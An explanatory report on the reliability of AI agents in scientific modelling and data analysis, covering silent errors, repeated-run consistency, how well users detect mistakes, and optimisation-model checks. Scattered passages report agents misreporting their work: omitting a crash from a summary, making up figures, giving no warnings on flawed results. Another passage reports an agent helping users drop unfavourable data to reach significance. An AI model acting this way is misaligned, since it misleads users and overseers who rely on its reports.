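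The researchers then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 language models from eight families. One input, the person's department, accepted at least 18 terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not recognise. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed this way. This result supports using the validated tool catalogues discussed later.

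Ninety-four runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried another term in 11 of these but never found one that worked. In 41 per cent of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12 per cent it made up a figure. One agent dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 rows. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose software relayed the requests and rejected most of the faulty ones, but the failures that got through came from the data services.

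Their method for detecting ignored filters missed one kind of error, which they found by reading the requests. A car-sales service described vehicle condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. Comparing search results can't expose this error unless the person checking knows what the user asked for.

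### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Scientific workflows chain many such calls together. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and an error in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs four errors in five. The chance of a remaining error at each step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance that all ten are right becomes

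0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Repairing errors matters as much as detecting them. If the check can only stop the run, the agent finishes about 66 per cent of its runs (0.96¹⁰). About 90 per cent of the finished answers are right, but a third of the requests get no answer.

If ten independent steps are 95 per cent reliable on average, the workflow succeeds at most 60 per cent of the time, and it reaches that limit only when all the steps are equally reliable. Real steps rarely are. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the average is still 95 per cent, but the workflow succeeds only half the time.

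Steps can also fail together. If the only error were a misreading of the request that spoiled all ten steps in 5 per cent of runs, the other 95 per cent would be entirely right. In the spoiled runs, the steps would all agree with one another, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The furnace model with the wrong inlet velocity had this problem, because every later simulation used the same wrong number.

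*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors spread when later steps reuse a wrong table, filter or identifier as if it were correct, producing output that is consistent but wrong. This undermines the 90 per cent figure, because a correct calculation on the wrong table will pass a check that compares a step's output with its input. It does not affect the 60 per cent figure, which counts only runs where nothing goes wrong.

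Early mistakes may also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 20 per cent of agents' failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions, resemble this pattern. The figure is 48 per cent for ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and 33 per cent for WebShop, which simulates shopping. These estimates come from the researchers' reading of annotated failures, and deciding which steps count as mistakes is partly a matter of judgement.

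### The right settings and the wrong curve

The supernova example in the first section came from Rawat and Flek's study of CMBAgent, which also tested 14 much shorter tasks. All of them used CAMB, a program that calculates the expected patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Three set-ups attempted each task ten times, each time in a single pass, for 420 runs. Rawat and Flek report that all three used GPT-4o-mini, a language model far weaker than those of late 2026.

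| Set-up | Runs with a usable output file | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The score multiplies the accuracy of the settings by the accuracy of the resulting curve, and a run without a usable file scores zero. GPT-4o-mini alone nearly always failed visibly. Adding CMBAgent's tools and repeated attempts, but no documentation, mostly replaced these visible failures with silent ones. The model usually produced a usable file, but in 47 per cent of all runs, or about three-quarters of those with a usable file, the settings were largely right and the curve was wrong.

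With the documentation, CMBAgent scored close to 1 on most tasks but almost zero on two. One of these, which scored 0.09, involved a faint polarisation pattern in the radiation. CAMB normally multiplies each value in the curve by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. The task required values without this factor, but most runs left out the option that removes it, raw_cl=True. Rawat and Flek report that this made the curve wrong by a factor of roughly 100,000, which is consistent with the factor of about 159,000 at ℓ = 1,000. A cosmologist would immediately see that the scale was wrong, but a non-expert would not.

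In the other task, which scored 0.02, the agent had to show, at each scale, how well a procedure removes the distortion caused by gravity. It calculated the values correctly but then replaced them with their average. In both tasks, the agent called CAMB properly and went wrong while preparing the output, a step the documentation gave no guidance on.

### Four research problems without a warning

Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems, including the supernova one, with up to five attempts at each. For these, CMBAgent used a longer mode in which agents plan the work, criticise it and retry failed steps. Each problem had a known difficulty or a published answer to compare with. In none of the attempts did CMBAgent warn the user about the flaws in its results.

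For the galaxy NGC 3198, the agent had to infer the mass of the surrounding dark matter from how fast the galaxy rotates. The measurements cover only the inner part of the dark matter, where a heavy, loosely packed cloud can exert much the same pull as a lighter, denser one. The five mass estimates differed by a factor of about 800. Three runs also gave a density profile that was physically implausible or at the edge of the permitted range. In one run, the agent mentioned the stretched shape of its uncertainty region, a sign of this ambiguity, but did not qualify its estimates.

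Another problem was to find the planet mass at which the relation between mass and radius changes. The reference value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. One run reported "log M_b = 4.94", which Rawat and Flek could not compare with the other results because the scale was inconsistent. The mass is about 140 Earth masses if the logarithm is natural, which agrees well with the reference, but about 87,000 if it is base 10. The run may have calculated the mass correctly and only omitted the logarithm's base when reporting it.

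The last problem used galaxies that bend the light of more distant ones. Four of the five runs produced no usable output. The fifth overestimated the speed of the stars in these galaxies by about 5 per cent compared with direct measurements. The published excess is 1.9 ± 0.8 per cent, and the run's output did not mention the difference.

### Why supernovae alone cannot fix the Hubble constant

As the first section explained, the supernova data cannot separate the Hubble constant from the supernovae's intrinsic brightness. A short calculation shows why. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object. A supernova's apparent magnitude m depends on its intrinsic magnitude M and its distance d in parsecs:

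m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10)

Astronomers get the distance from the supernova's redshift, which shows how much the universe has expanded since the light set out. For a given redshift and share of dark energy, the distance is inversely proportional to the Hubble constant H₀. If H₀ is 10 per cent higher, every supernova is closer by a factor of 1.1 and should look brighter by

5 log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 0.207 magnitudes

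But if every supernova is also intrinsically fainter by 0.207 magnitudes, the two changes cancel and the predicted measurements stay the same. More supernovae would not help, because the cancellation is exact for each one. To find M, the intrinsic brightness, astronomers must measure the distance to some supernovae separately. The share of dark energy does change how brightness varies with redshift, and the agent estimated it well.

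Rawat and Flek call fitting H₀ a deviation from the task, although their own prompt asks for it, and their explanation of the result is also incomplete. If the result had reflected only the range the agent allowed in advance, from 50 to 90, its uncertainty would have been about 40/√12, or 11.5, but the run they print gives 69.99 ± 0.34. The value more likely comes from the data file, which lists distances already calculated from the brightness. Whoever calculated them had to assume an intrinsic brightness, and so, in effect, a Hubble constant of about 70. The agent then recovered this assumption with a small error bar, and a user would have no way of knowing that the result reflected a choice someone made while preparing the file.

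### The same mistake in every run

Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, show that users can learn little about an agent's work by repeating an analysis to see whether the answer stays the same. They used public records on 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and a published analysis for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in three modes: Chat, Code, which runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork, which has the most freedom. It attempted three assignments three times each in every mode, for 27 runs. One assignment asked only for research questions, another gave the aims and left the agent to plan and run the analysis, and the third supplied a detailed plan.

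One analysis measured how long an eye took to reach good vision, defined as at least 70 letters on an eye chart. When the agent made its own plan, all six runs in Chat and Code and one run in Cowork included only 5,794 of the 5,978 eyes in the published analysis. The code wrongly left out 184 eyes that lay exactly on a boundary because it used a strict inequality. Similarly, a study of adults that selects "age > 18" instead of "age ≥ 18" loses everyone who is exactly 18.

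This error hardly changed the main result. Five of the six runs reported that each extra letter of vision at the start multiplied the rate of reaching the target by 1.075. Over five letters this gives 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436, almost the same as the published 1.434. The runs agreed on both a correct estimate and an incorrect number of patients, so a user could not tell from their agreement which figure was right.

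With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right eyes, but all eight made a different error. They included the number of injections in the formula, even though the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and an explanation of why. Four runs reported values between 1.22 and 1.26 for the effect of five extra letters, and the other four reported about 1.43. A user comparing the eight answers could not choose between the two groups by majority vote.

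One Cowork run produced a model that seemed better than the published one. Its concordance, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, was 0.867 instead of 0.749. The agent had used Python instead of R and split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference, which inflated the concordance. The same run reversed another effect, and the agent wrote in its summary that better vision at the start was "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision. Someone who read only the summary would probably have mistaken this error for a real finding.

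Information also went missing between the plan, the code and the report. Two of the agent's best plans led to some of its worst code. One plan specified vision as a continuous measure, but the script treated it as categorical and crashed. The agent fixed the problem and reported the new results without mentioning the crash, so the saved script and the summary no longer matched.

Keane and colleagues found that the published analysis also had flaws. Its data violated an assumption of the statistical model, and its code did not account for patients who contributed data from both eyes. The agents followed the usual method without testing its assumptions, but when told to run the tests, they did so in 17 of 18 later runs. The study, which calls for mandatory expert review, covers only one dataset and one language model.

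### What agreement between runs is worth

Repeated runs help most when their errors are independent. The first section compared two agents that are both 90 per cent accurate. Three runs of the agent that fails at random will all be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the agent that always fails on the same tasks. When the second agent's runs are all wrong, they may well give the same wrong answer.

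*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that real models behave more like the agent that always fails on the same tasks. It tested five open-weight models on two benchmarks. In every combination of model and benchmark, the model's stable preference for certain answers to certain questions was enough to explain all the agreement on wrong answers. Repeated runs can be statistically independent and still share a mistake, because each starts from the same model and question.

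Disagreement between runs is more informative. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports 8,000 runs on 200 questions that required searching several documents. When an agent's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82 to 87 per cent of its answers were correct. With four or more sequences, 41 to 65 per cent were correct. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar gap in workflows with several tools. Accuracy was 90.2 per cent when runs mostly chose the same tools in the same order and 61.2 per cent when they did not.

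A majority vote among three runs added no more than two percentage points in Mehta's tests, because an early wrong step often committed a run to the wrong path. Accepting only unanimous answers worked better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, 87 to 88 per cent of unanimous answers were correct, but the agents left about 40 to 45 per cent of the questions unanswered. With Gemini 3 Pro, only 73 per cent of unanimous answers were correct.

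Greater consistency can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and consistent of the four models. Sixty-one per cent of its errors were on questions where its runs took nearly the same path each time, compared with 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these errors were only spelling differences that the scoring did not recognise.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene statistics ten times each and asked them to pick out genes by stated rules. In one test, a ranking of 20 borderline genes, each model repeated its own list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly. Only 14 per cent of the genes in either GPT-5.2's list or the reference were in both, and Claude's list shared no genes with the reference. In another test, Claude returned 20 gene names per run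 that were not in the table. It also scored zero on the simplest task, selecting genes below a fixed threshold, so it may have failed to read the table properly. If so, its ten identical answers would show only that it failed in the same way each time.

Someone who repeats a run should therefore change something, such as the software or the wording of the request. In the eye study, two of the three Cowork runs found the right number of patients, but none of the Chat or Code runs did. Comparing modes would have exposed a discrepancy that repeating the run within Chat or Code could not.

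### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

An agent can receive the right information from its tools, interpret it correctly, and still ignore it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had to identify a molecule from its spectra. The agent proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that the structure was therefore wrong, but then submitted it as the final answer on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

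In another run, a tool gave the same model a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one. The agent said it would go through the list, but turned to a different calculation and began guessing structures one at a time.

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science and examined the reasoning in about 620 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence and the links between them. Three experts checked a sample of 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels. The table gives the share of runs in which each pattern occurred:

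| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| One hypothesis tested in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Agents left evidence unused in 68 per cent of runs and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26 per cent. The first figure sounds worse than it is because, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, it counts runs where this happened at least once, and an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the three models and made the most tool calls. The share of runs with unused evidence was highest, at 82 per cent, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as running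 a molecular simulation, although the best agents did very well on the guided versions of these tasks.

The 26 per cent is also a share of all runs, including those where the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it isn't the share of contradictions that the agents handled properly. The unresolved contradictions, which are the clearest evidence of a problem, occurred in nearly a quarter of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

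Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through an earlier run. For tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the results. Steps from a failed run did little harm on these tasks, which is some evidence against the idea that early mistakes always lead to more. For identifying molecules or unknown ions, successful steps helped only when the agent was given almost the whole solution.

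These models are older than those available in late 2026, and the agents used only simple control programs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter program that makes the agent link every change in its beliefs to a specific piece of evidence. A specialist can then trace how the agent reached its conclusion, although the agent still interprets the evidence.

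## What users without expertise can and cannot detect

Users without training usually read the agent's report but not its log, so they have to judge the formulation from whatever signs the report contains.

### What the usual signs are worth

A sign helps users judge a formulation only if it appears more often with right formulations than with wrong ones. By that standard, a clean run is now only weak evidence. In the mechanics benchmark by Gerstmayr and colleagues, knowing that a simulation had finished raised the chance that it was right from 73.0 to 81.0 per cent for the eight best open-weight models, but only from 91.4 to 91.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

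| Sign | What it shows | Information about the formulation |
|---|---|---|
| The run finished | The software accepted the inputs | Almost none with strong models |
| "Optimal" or "converged" | The solver solved the stated problem | Rules out contradictory constraints, but little else |
| A neat figure | The plotting code works | None by itself; some if the figure includes raw data or measurements |
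| A confident explanation | The model can write fluently about the result | Almost none, unless the reader can check it |
| Several runs agree | The agent's choices are stable | Little, because runs can share a mistake; disagreement is a real warning |
| Assumptions listed in everyday language | How the agent understood the request | Useful where the user knows the facts, though the code may differ |
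| A clash with something the user knows | Either the result or the user's belief is wrong | Often strong, but it doesn't locate the error |

The last two signs are the best ones a lay user has, and both depend on knowledge from outside the computation. But even a justified objection does not show how to fix the error. *TACIT* (2026) points out that when users reject a recommended plan and supply a better one, their correction does not identify the missing constraint.

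For example, suppose the lamp workshop's owner rejects the plan for 20 lamps and 60 clocks and enters 30 lamps and 40 clocks instead. The agent could add the missing rule (at least 30 lamps) or a false one (at most 40 clocks), and either would make the owner's plan optimal. If a breakdown then cuts machine time to 90 hours, the true rule gives 30 lamps and 30 clocks. The false rule gives 25 lamps and 40 clocks, which earns $100 more but breaks the contract. The owner can prevent this by giving the reason for the correction along with the new numbers.

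### Business users who were told to look for mistakes

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) reports what seems to be the closest experiment to a lay user checking a model. Its participants were ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. Llama-3.1-70B, a weak model by late-2026 standards, wrote the code and explained it in plain language, and the participants saw only the explanations.

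The conditions favoured detection. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8, and everyone had to restate the AI's method before criticising it. Virk and Liu had also corrected the explanations by hand to match the code.

The ten participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. One task asked for the price between $800 and $1,200 that would raise sales most. The AI tried only $1,000, and five participants noticed. Another task asked the AI to maximise sales by adjusting advertising, prices and other factors "within reasonable ranges". The AI interpreted this as the ranges in the historical data, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. No participant objected, although a marketing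 manager would know that the budget could be increased.

This last mistake is an unwanted constraint, like those in optimisation models, and spotting it required no knowledge of statistics. Participants criticised what the explanation contained more often than what it left out. This suggests that users may miss many of the errors described in earlier sections, because those errors are omissions, such as a missing contract, density or collinearity check.

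Ten people are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and some of the flaws on the researchers' list are matters of judgement. The participants also had no stake in the company, and Virk and Liu accept that people might notice more in their own work. The model's weakness matters less, because the experiment measured whether participants noticed flaws.

### How people with more training check

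Users with scientific training do not necessarily check much more. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each respondent described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's code. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62 per cent.

Respondents ran the code in 53 per cent of the accounts, inspected the output in about 23 per cent, read the code in 19 per cent, and compared the result with a known one in 8 per cent. They used automated tests in only 3 per cent and asked another person in 2 per cent. Their confidence in their checking was unrelated to which of the common checks they reported, or how many.

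The 59 accounts of mathematical and scientific computing are the most relevant here, and they describe somewhat better checking. More than half mention several checks, and only seven respondents relied solely on running the code. But one described a function "with heavy math that I didn't fully understand" and tested only whether it behaved as expected. People don't report everything they do, so the true rates of checking are probably higher. However, these respondents had a median of six years' programming experience, which a non-expert user does not have.

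In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten specialists in spatial biology, the study of how cells are arranged in tissue, work for about an hour each with Claude Science, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. All ten brought their own images. They consulted images more than any other source, and all ten rated a full explanation and code as not enough to trust a result they couldn't see.

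Images deserve more trust than most plots because the biologists could check the computed cell boundaries by laying them over the tissue image. Getting a usable view could be slow, and one participant waited 24 minutes after the agent's first failed script before the right viewer opened. Knowledge of the specimen also helped. Another participant could confirm the agent's warning about one image channel because they knew the laboratory had run out of the antibody for it.

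A doctoral researcher with five years' experience in the field saw unusually large cells and attributed them to the tissue, when the actual cause was that the agent had chosen an unsuitable method of finding cell boundaries. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the analyses were correct, so the study shows how experts look for errors but not how many they miss. It is still the closest of these studies to real scientific work with a current agent. Many simulations and nearly all optimisation models have no equivalent of the tissue image for users to inspect.

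The best figures for how often people miss errors come from a different field, the assessment of teaching. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, first alone and then with scores and reasons from Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts clearly disagreed with 44 per cent of these planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point ones.

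At these rates, many errors would remain. Suppose ten of every 100 AI outputs are wrong. An expert would object to about four of the ten, and to nine of the 90 correct outputs. Two in three objections would be mistaken, and about 6.5 per cent of the outputs that passed would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent before the check.

Scoring a video is very different from checking a simulation, and in most respects it is easier. The experts already had their own score to compare with the AI's, and the researchers kept only planted errors that anyone could verify from the video. The experts did worse when they needed outside knowledge. All 12 accepted a biology video that put DNA copying in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, an error the AI had found.

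### A strange result is a weak alarm

*There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested whether a serious error would produce a result odd enough to make people look again. The study involved no AI and took place in a recruitment exercise for research posts at the World Bank. Candidates estimated the effect of a teaching programme on test scores. The data used 99 to mark a missing score, as the documentation explained, and anyone who treated 99 as a real score got a wrong answer.

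The candidates had just read about six earlier trials with positive effects. The true effect in their own data was about zero, but the mistake made the first estimate positive for half of them and negative for the other half. Among candidates who had shown they could run a regression, 7.8 per cent of those who got a positive estimate noticed the problem, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who got a negative one.

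When Ferman and Finamor include the candidates' next answer, they estimate the difference at 1.4 percentage points, and describe people as almost 20 per cent more likely to find an error when the result is unexpected. The estimate is borderline statistically significant. For users of agents, it matters more that over 90 per cent of the candidates missed the error in either case, although they had written the code themselves and nearly all had a master's degree or were studying for one.

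### Following the AI when it is wrong

Besides failing to notice errors, users may abandon a correct opinion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this second problem in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 people without tutoring experience. After a short lesson, participants judged, yes or no, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They judged 20 examples on their own and 20 in each of four versions with advice from GPT-4, which was right on 16 of every 20.

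The people without tutoring experience followed the advice more, and it raised their accuracy from 71.4 per cent to between 74.2 and 76.8 per cent, depending on how the advice was presented. But on the examples where the AI was wrong, their error rate rose from 54 per cent to between 76 and 84 per cent. The tutors' error rate on those examples also rose, from 52 per cent to between 65 and 75 per cent.

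Over 20 questions in the version with the most explanation, the untrained group gained an average of about 2.3 right answers where the AI was right and lost 1.2 where it was wrong. If they had followed a less accurate AI just as readily, the net gain would have disappeared once its accuracy fell below about 68 per cent.

Tutoring judgements are very different from scientific modelling. Participants could already answer most of the questions alone, and the trained tutors did no better at this than the others, so the study is weak evidence about real expertise. The researchers also made sure that the AI was right on the first five examples, which may have encouraged people to trust it. Someone who asks an agent for a reactor simulation has no initial answer of their own to abandon, so they can only accept the agent's answer or do without it.

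Users normally correct excessive trust when they see a tool fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five visible errors. Participants could then bid to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents for success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. When nearly all of an agent's failures are silent, users see a record of apparent successes and have no reason to trust it less.

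### Explanations and their limits

Users without expertise lack the knowledge they need to judge an agent's explanations, so explanations may not help them detect modelling errors. For example, the newcomer with the graphene simulation received physically sound explanations of models that were wrong.

Experiments support this concern. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, written reasons made people more likely to follow wrong advice, without a significant gain in accuracy. The untrained group also took longer with written reasons, about 12 seconds per example compared with 7 for the AI's verdict alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of presenting AI help to people labelling items. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct label by more than half compared with no help. When the help included no verdict, the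 drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

Withholding the AI's answer can make users less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested participants on questions where the AI had low confidence. Those who saw its suggestion adopted it 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Others answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, which avoided this pattern of reliance. But their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower where the AI was right, and not significantly different where it was wrong. Among participants who saw a wrong suggestion and rejected it, only 29 per cent answered correctly.

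Some kinds of help work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made users rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, and that contradictions within an explanation worked as a warning. In a modelling task, users can check a source to confirm that someone published a parameter or an equation, but it is harder for them to tell whether it suits their problem. The source can also be wrong, as the published tritium model with the missing term was.

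Layout also helped in a second survey by Virk and Liu, with 18 new participants. When the explanation listed the AI's steps separately, eight of nine people noticed that it had tried only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted them. But on four of the eight tasks, the participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, so the overall effect is unclear.

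The most useful result for agents comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others worked out what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both may have been counterproductive. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, however, so a company that relied on customer ratings would choose the less effective version.

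Writing tasks contain few technical assumptions that a lay user cannot judge, so the benefit could be smaller in scientific modelling.

### The dispute over wider access

Sceptics argue that giving these tools to non-experts spreads errors that nobody around them can find. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, warn that AI could do more harm than good in science without clear protocols to catch errors. An essay published by Boston University describes computational biologists with little background in Python development who spot-checked the output of AI-written code, but not the code itself. Social Science Space (2026) adds the longer-term concern that early-career researchers may never develop the reasoning skills they would need to notice a problem, which is a plausible prediction rather than a measured effect.

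When analysis takes little effort, users also try more analyses. Analysts' limited time used to restrict how many they could try. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports on an agent that helps company staff compare two versions of a product. Some users wanted a positive result, and in a number of sessions the agent helped them look for one, for example by suggesting that they remove readings from unfavourable days. If a change has no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold still have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

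The argument for giving non-experts access to these agents starts with what they would do otherwise. Few small firms or clinics can hire an optimisation specialist. *VeriSimpl* presents language models as a way to lower that barrier, but acknowledges that the user now has to do the checking. Virk and Liu note that business staff without an analyst already make do with improvised analyses. One of the spatial biologists said the work would have been impossible without the agent.

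Human researchers also make and miss errors. Ferman and Finamor cite a large replication project that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes AI reviewers finding code that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity, a problem that human reviewers of the same work had not raised. The AI reviewers caught mistakes such as a yearly cycle set to 365 days for stock-market data, which has about 252 trading days a year.

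Both sides can be right about different users, because the answer depends on how much a wrong result costs. Suppose the workshop owner, working alone, would make 40 lamps and 20 clocks for $2,200. The agent's correct plan earns $2,400, a gain of $200. The plan without the contract earns $2,600, but if the customer then charges a penalty of $1,000, the owner ends up $600 worse off than without the agent. The agent is worth using only if it is right more than three times in four:

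200p > 600(1 − p), so p > 0.75

With a penalty of $3,000, it has to be right about 93 per cent of the time. Checking lowers the required accuracy. The first threshold would drop from 75 to about 65 per cent if the owner detected errors as well as the experts who scored teaching videos, raised false alarms at the same rate, and fell back on the old plan after every objection.

None of the studies above measures all the quantities in this calculation for a modelling task. The tutoring study compared people with and without AI, but on yes-or-no judgements. The business study used realistic modelling tasks but had no group working without AI. The consulting tasks in *OR-License* put a value on each plan, but no lay user decided whether to accept it.

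A trial could settle the dispute by giving non-experts real problems whose answers only the researchers know, and randomly assigning them to work with an agent, whatever they use now, or a specialist. Participants would need to be free not to act on a result, since a user who distrusts a bad plan loses little. The researchers would then compare the consequences of the decisions, including rare but serious mistakes, which an average accuracy score would hide. They would also need to count how many analyses each group ran, because a more accurate agent can still cause more harm if people use it for many more decisions.

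## Testing an optimisation model without a known answer

An experienced modeller can check a colleague's optimisation model without rebuilding it, by asking how the answer changes when the data change. For example, a larger budget shouldn't make the best plan worse, and a delivery plan should cost nothing if nobody orders anything. A program can run such checks too, by changing a number from the user's request, solving the model again, and testing whether the answer changes as it should, given that number's role in the problem.

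### Changing the contract

Under its contract, the lamp workshop must make at least 30 lamps a week. The table shows the best profit if that minimum changes to 60 or 10 and everything else stays the same.

| Optimisation model | Contract for 30 | Contract for 60 | Contract for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $2,400 | No feasible plan | $2,600 |
| Contract left out | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Contract reversed (a ≤ 30) | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,500 |

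Sixty lamps need 120 machine hours and the workshop has 100, so a correct model must be infeasible. The model without the contract still returns $2,600, because the solver never receives the figure of 60 lamps.

Lowering the contract from 30 lamps to 10 exposes the reversed inequality. In a correct model, whatever its other numbers are, relaxing a requirement can't lower the best profit, for the same reason that removing a constraint can't. In the reversed model, this change tightens the limit from a ≤ 30 to a ≤ 10, so the best plan becomes 10 lamps and 70 clocks, and the profit drops by $100.

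For the test with 10 lamps, the user only needs to know that the contract sets a minimum. For the test with 60, someone first has to establish that 60 lamps are impossible. Here that takes one multiplication, but in a problem with thousands of variables it may take a correct model, which the user lacks.

### ReLoop's 5 per cent threshold

ReLoop, the system that Lian and colleagues tested on retail planning problems, automates this kind of check. The language model that wrote the program also lists up to ten constraints and ten objective terms that the description calls for, and names the number behind each. ReLoop then changes each number drastically. It cuts capacities and costs to a thousandth, for instance, and multiplies demands and revenues by 100. If z is the original best value and z′ the new one, the relative change is

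r = |z′ − z| / |z|

If r is below 5 per cent, ReLoop warns that the constraint or term is probably missing and asks the language model to repair the program. It records a change of 5 to 30 per cent as uncertain and takes no action. It treats the constraint or term as present if the change is larger, or if a constraint test gives an infeasible result.

In the workshop, ReLoop would raise the contract to 3,000 lamps. The correct model becomes infeasible and passes. The model without the contract returns $2,600 again, so r is zero and ReLoop issues a warning. The model with the contract reversed gets the same warning, which is useful even though the contract isn't missing.

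ReLoop also undoes any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4 per cent, to protect programs that were already right. In the workshop example, this rule would undo the correct repair, because restoring the contract lowers the profit by 7.7 per cent, from $2,600 to $2,400. The owner would then get the warning together with the old plan.

With ReLoop, Claude Opus 4.6's share of correct answers on the retail problems rose from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent, entirely because of a prompt that makes the language model understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code, and compare the code with the description in separate stages. The tests added nothing on these problems, but on the shorter problems of MAMO-ComplexLP they raised the same model's accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 per cent by correcting 11 answers and spoiling two. They raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy there by two percentage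 points.

Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. On the shorter problems, programs often lacked a single constraint or cost. On the retail problems, the language model often structured the whole problem wrongly, and the results of such a program can still change plausibly whenever a number is changed. Another weakness is that the same language model writes the program and lists the constraints to test. If it misses the contract both times, ReLoop never tests for it.

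### When a correct model does not react

A correct model can also fail ReLoop's test. Suppose the workshop rents a warehouse with room for 100,000 pieces. A thousandth of that is 100 pieces, still more than the 70 in the best plan, so the profit stays at $2,400 and ReLoop wrongly reports that the storage limit is missing. The best plan is also below the van's limit of 80 pieces, but that limit causes no false alarm because a thousandth of 80 leaves no room for the 30 lamps.

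False alarms also occur when the best plan leaves a resource unused. In their July 2026 paper on falsification tests, Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that has to decide which of three depots to operate. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week and leaves the Aston depot closed. No crates pass through Aston, so shrinking its capacity changes nothing, and a ReLoop-style test therefore flagged the model even though it was correct.

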